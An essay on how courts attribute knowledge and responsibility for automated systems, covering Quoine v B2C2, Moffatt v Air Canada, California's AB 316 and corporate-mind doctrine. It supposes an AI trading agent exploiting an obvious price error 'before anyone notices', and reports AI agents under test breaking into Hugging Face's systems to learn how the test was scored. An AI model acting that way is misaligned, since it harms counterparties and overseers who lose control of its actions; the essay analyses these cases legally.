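Contract law sometimes requires a court to determine what someone knew, which is difficult when two programs made the contract. B2C2, a trading firm, sold the cryptocurrency ether for bitcoin on an exchange run by Quoine. B2C2's program set its prices from the orders already on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed the program almost alone, foresaw that there might be too few orders for it to run, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether.

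In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own trading program, which lost access to outside prices. The program had placed most of the orders on the exchange, and without it, orders became scarce. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. That price was at or just below Boonen's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

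A contract may not bind someone who was mistaken about its terms if the other side knew of the mistake. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), B2C2's program made the contracts, and nobody at the firm knew about the trades until they were over. Four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until it made the contracts. They asked whether he had set the price knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he was not, and that he had mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect his firm if something unexpected happened. The majority also thought the two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts.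 Quoine therefore had no right to cancel the trades.

The majority relied on the program being deterministic, which they defined as always producing the same output from the same input. They could therefore infer what its author had in mind from what the program did. SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* quotes the trial judge as saying that the programs "have no mind of their own" and are no different from a kitchen blender that saves a cook some work. But he expected the law to develop, particularly for computers with artificial intelligence that one could describe as having a mind of their own.

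*Quoine* is hard to apply to a language model because "deterministic" covered two properties. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on how the Singapore rules might apply to newer systems, describes deterministic algorithms as producing the same output from the same input and as applying pre-programmed rules to reach pre-set conclusions. A language model can have the first property without the second. Engineers can make it repeat an answer exactly, but nobody wrote a rule for that answer, and its developers may be as surprised by it as anyone else.

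The second property can also exist without the first. Boonen could have had his program draw its fallback price at random from between 9 and 11 bitcoin. The program would no longer have been deterministic, but his reasons for choosing that range would have been just as relevant to what B2C2 knew. His state of mind mattered mainly because he had picked the price, not because the program was deterministic.

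Suppose that a firm gives an AI agent some ether and tells it to trade at a profit. The agent finds a buyer offering 250 times the market rate. Before selling, it writes that the buyer's system must have broken down and that it should act before anyone notices. The model's developers have never heard of the exchange, and the firm's staff are asleep. A court that looked only at what people knew would find that nobody at the firm knew of the mistake, even though the firm's own records described it. The majority would also consider what the person running the program had learned before the sale and should have foreseen. This test might cover a firm whose agent had behaved this way before, but probably not the first occasion.

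A court could instead treat what the agent wrote as the firm's knowledge, as it often does with what an employee knows. It would need to be careful, since a model's written reasoning can leave out what actually influenced it. To rule that the firm can't profit from a mistake recorded in its own system, the court wouldn't have to conclude that the agent knew anything the way a person does.

Lord Mance, the dissenting judge in *Quoine*, asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, a test that required no search for a mind. The answer was easy, because Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance thought a court could undo trades so obviously caused by an error, provided nobody else had come to depend on them. Computers, he wrote, are "outworkers, not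 overlords". The majority found it artificial to imagine people looking over trades they had agreed to leave to machines. That is a fair objection, but Mance's test has the advantage of working the same way for a blender, B2C2's program or a language model.

### When the company points to the machine

Nobody in these three cases argued that the computer itself was responsible. Air Canada came closer to arguing this in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. It replied that customers could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days. That was wrong, as another page of the same website made clear. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal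 took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It awarded Moffatt about $650 in damages.

The ruling against the airline doesn't show whether the chatbot chose its answer, because the airline would almost certainly have lost if a human employee had given the same advice. An employer normally has to pay for an employee's carelessness at work, even though the employee chose what to say.

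California has since adopted a related rule in Assembly Bill 316, which has been in force since January 2026 and applies to lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. A defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the case, and the defendant may still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. The statute bars the autonomy defence without settling whether it is ever true, and it defines artificial intelligence partly as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy".

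They had a practical reason to forbid the autonomy defence. An AI system has no money to pay damages, so if autonomy were a defence, an injured person might have nobody to sue, and companies would gain by giving their systems more independence. The reason would hold even if the systems chose as freely as people do. One party's choice need not reduce another's responsibility, as in the example of the friend who handed Oswald the gun.

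AB 316 seems stricter in one respect than the usual rules about employees. An employer can often escape liability by showing that an employee was away on personal business, which judges traditionally call a "frolic". The statute appears to remove the nearest equivalent for AI, the defense that the system acted autonomously. But a developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model would do, and that may be most of what a company means when it calls a system autonomous. Courts will have to decide where to draw the line between the two arguments.

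List observes that judges treat a person's free will as a precondition for many kinds of liability, from breach of contract to crime, and that they look for ordinary choice and control. A competent adult who signs a contract normally has both, while someone who is drunk or acting under a compulsion may not. No one asked whether the tax office's computer, B2C2's program or Air Canada's chatbot had choice and control, because no one was proposing to hold these systems to a contract or punish them. The judges did not need to decide whether any of the systems could choose, and they left the question open.

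Investigators have to establish who is answerable for an AI agent's act and also explain the act itself, which they often do in terms of motive, as they might for a human suspect. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates such systems, reported in August that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the test was scored, and less by a wish to steal the answers. In September, Axios reported, a US senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach.

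There is no contradiction in this. The two possible motives would lead an agent to look for different things, so telling them apart helps explain what happened and may help prevent it from happening again. Explaining the agents' behavior by their motives means taking the intentional stance, and its success is some evidence that the agents had goals. That success doesn't show that they chose those goals freely, nor does the senator's inquiry count as evidence against it.

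### Companies as deciders

Companies such as OpenAI and Air Canada aren't human either, but judges routinely say that a company decided to close a factory or knew about a defect. In *Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum* (1915), Viscount Haldane said that a corporation has "no mind of its own" and looked for its mind in the person who directed it. The trial judge in *Quoine* said nearly the same thing about trading programs a century later. According to SCL, he also cited the British judge Lord Briggs, who said that courts are used to identifying a corporation's governing mind and will no doubt manage to do the same for robots.

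Deciding whose knowledge counted was easier in B2C2 than it would be in a large company, because Boonen was a director of the company and had also written its program. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop had charged full price for washing powder that Tesco was advertising at a discount, because the manager had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords acquitted Tesco, holding that the manager's fault was not the company's because he was not its directing mind. Legal rules therefore partly determine whose thoughts count as a company's, and legislators can change those rules. They could also make rules about whose knowledge counts as a language model's, but hundreds of people may have worked on its training without any of them having a particular answer in mind.

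A company's decision doesn't have to match what most of its directors think, either. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss how this can happen. Suppose a company ends a supplier's contract only if the supplier has broken it and the breach was serious. Its three directors hold the following views.

| | Was there a breach? | Would it be serious? | End the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
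| First director | yes | yes | yes |
| Second director | yes | no | no |
| Third director | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the board votes on the first two questions and then applies the policy, the company ends the contract, even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. It would be odd to say that nobody decided, because the company considered the relevant questions and acted on the answers. The decision belongs to the board as a whole in a way it doesn't belong to the second or third director.

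This makes it harder to argue that an AI agent can't decide anything because no single part of it does. But each step in the board's procedure was a person's judgement, so a critic of machine choice can say that the company gets its capacity to decide from its directors. An AI agent's parts have no such capacity, although a brain's neurons don't either.

The law treats companies as making decisions, but that doesn't settle whether machines can choose. A company can own property, sign contracts and be sued because legislators found this useful. A newborn baby can own a house without ever having made a deliberate choice. If California gave AI agents bank accounts and let people sue them, that would change who pays for the harm they cause, but it wouldn't make the agents any better at comparing their options.
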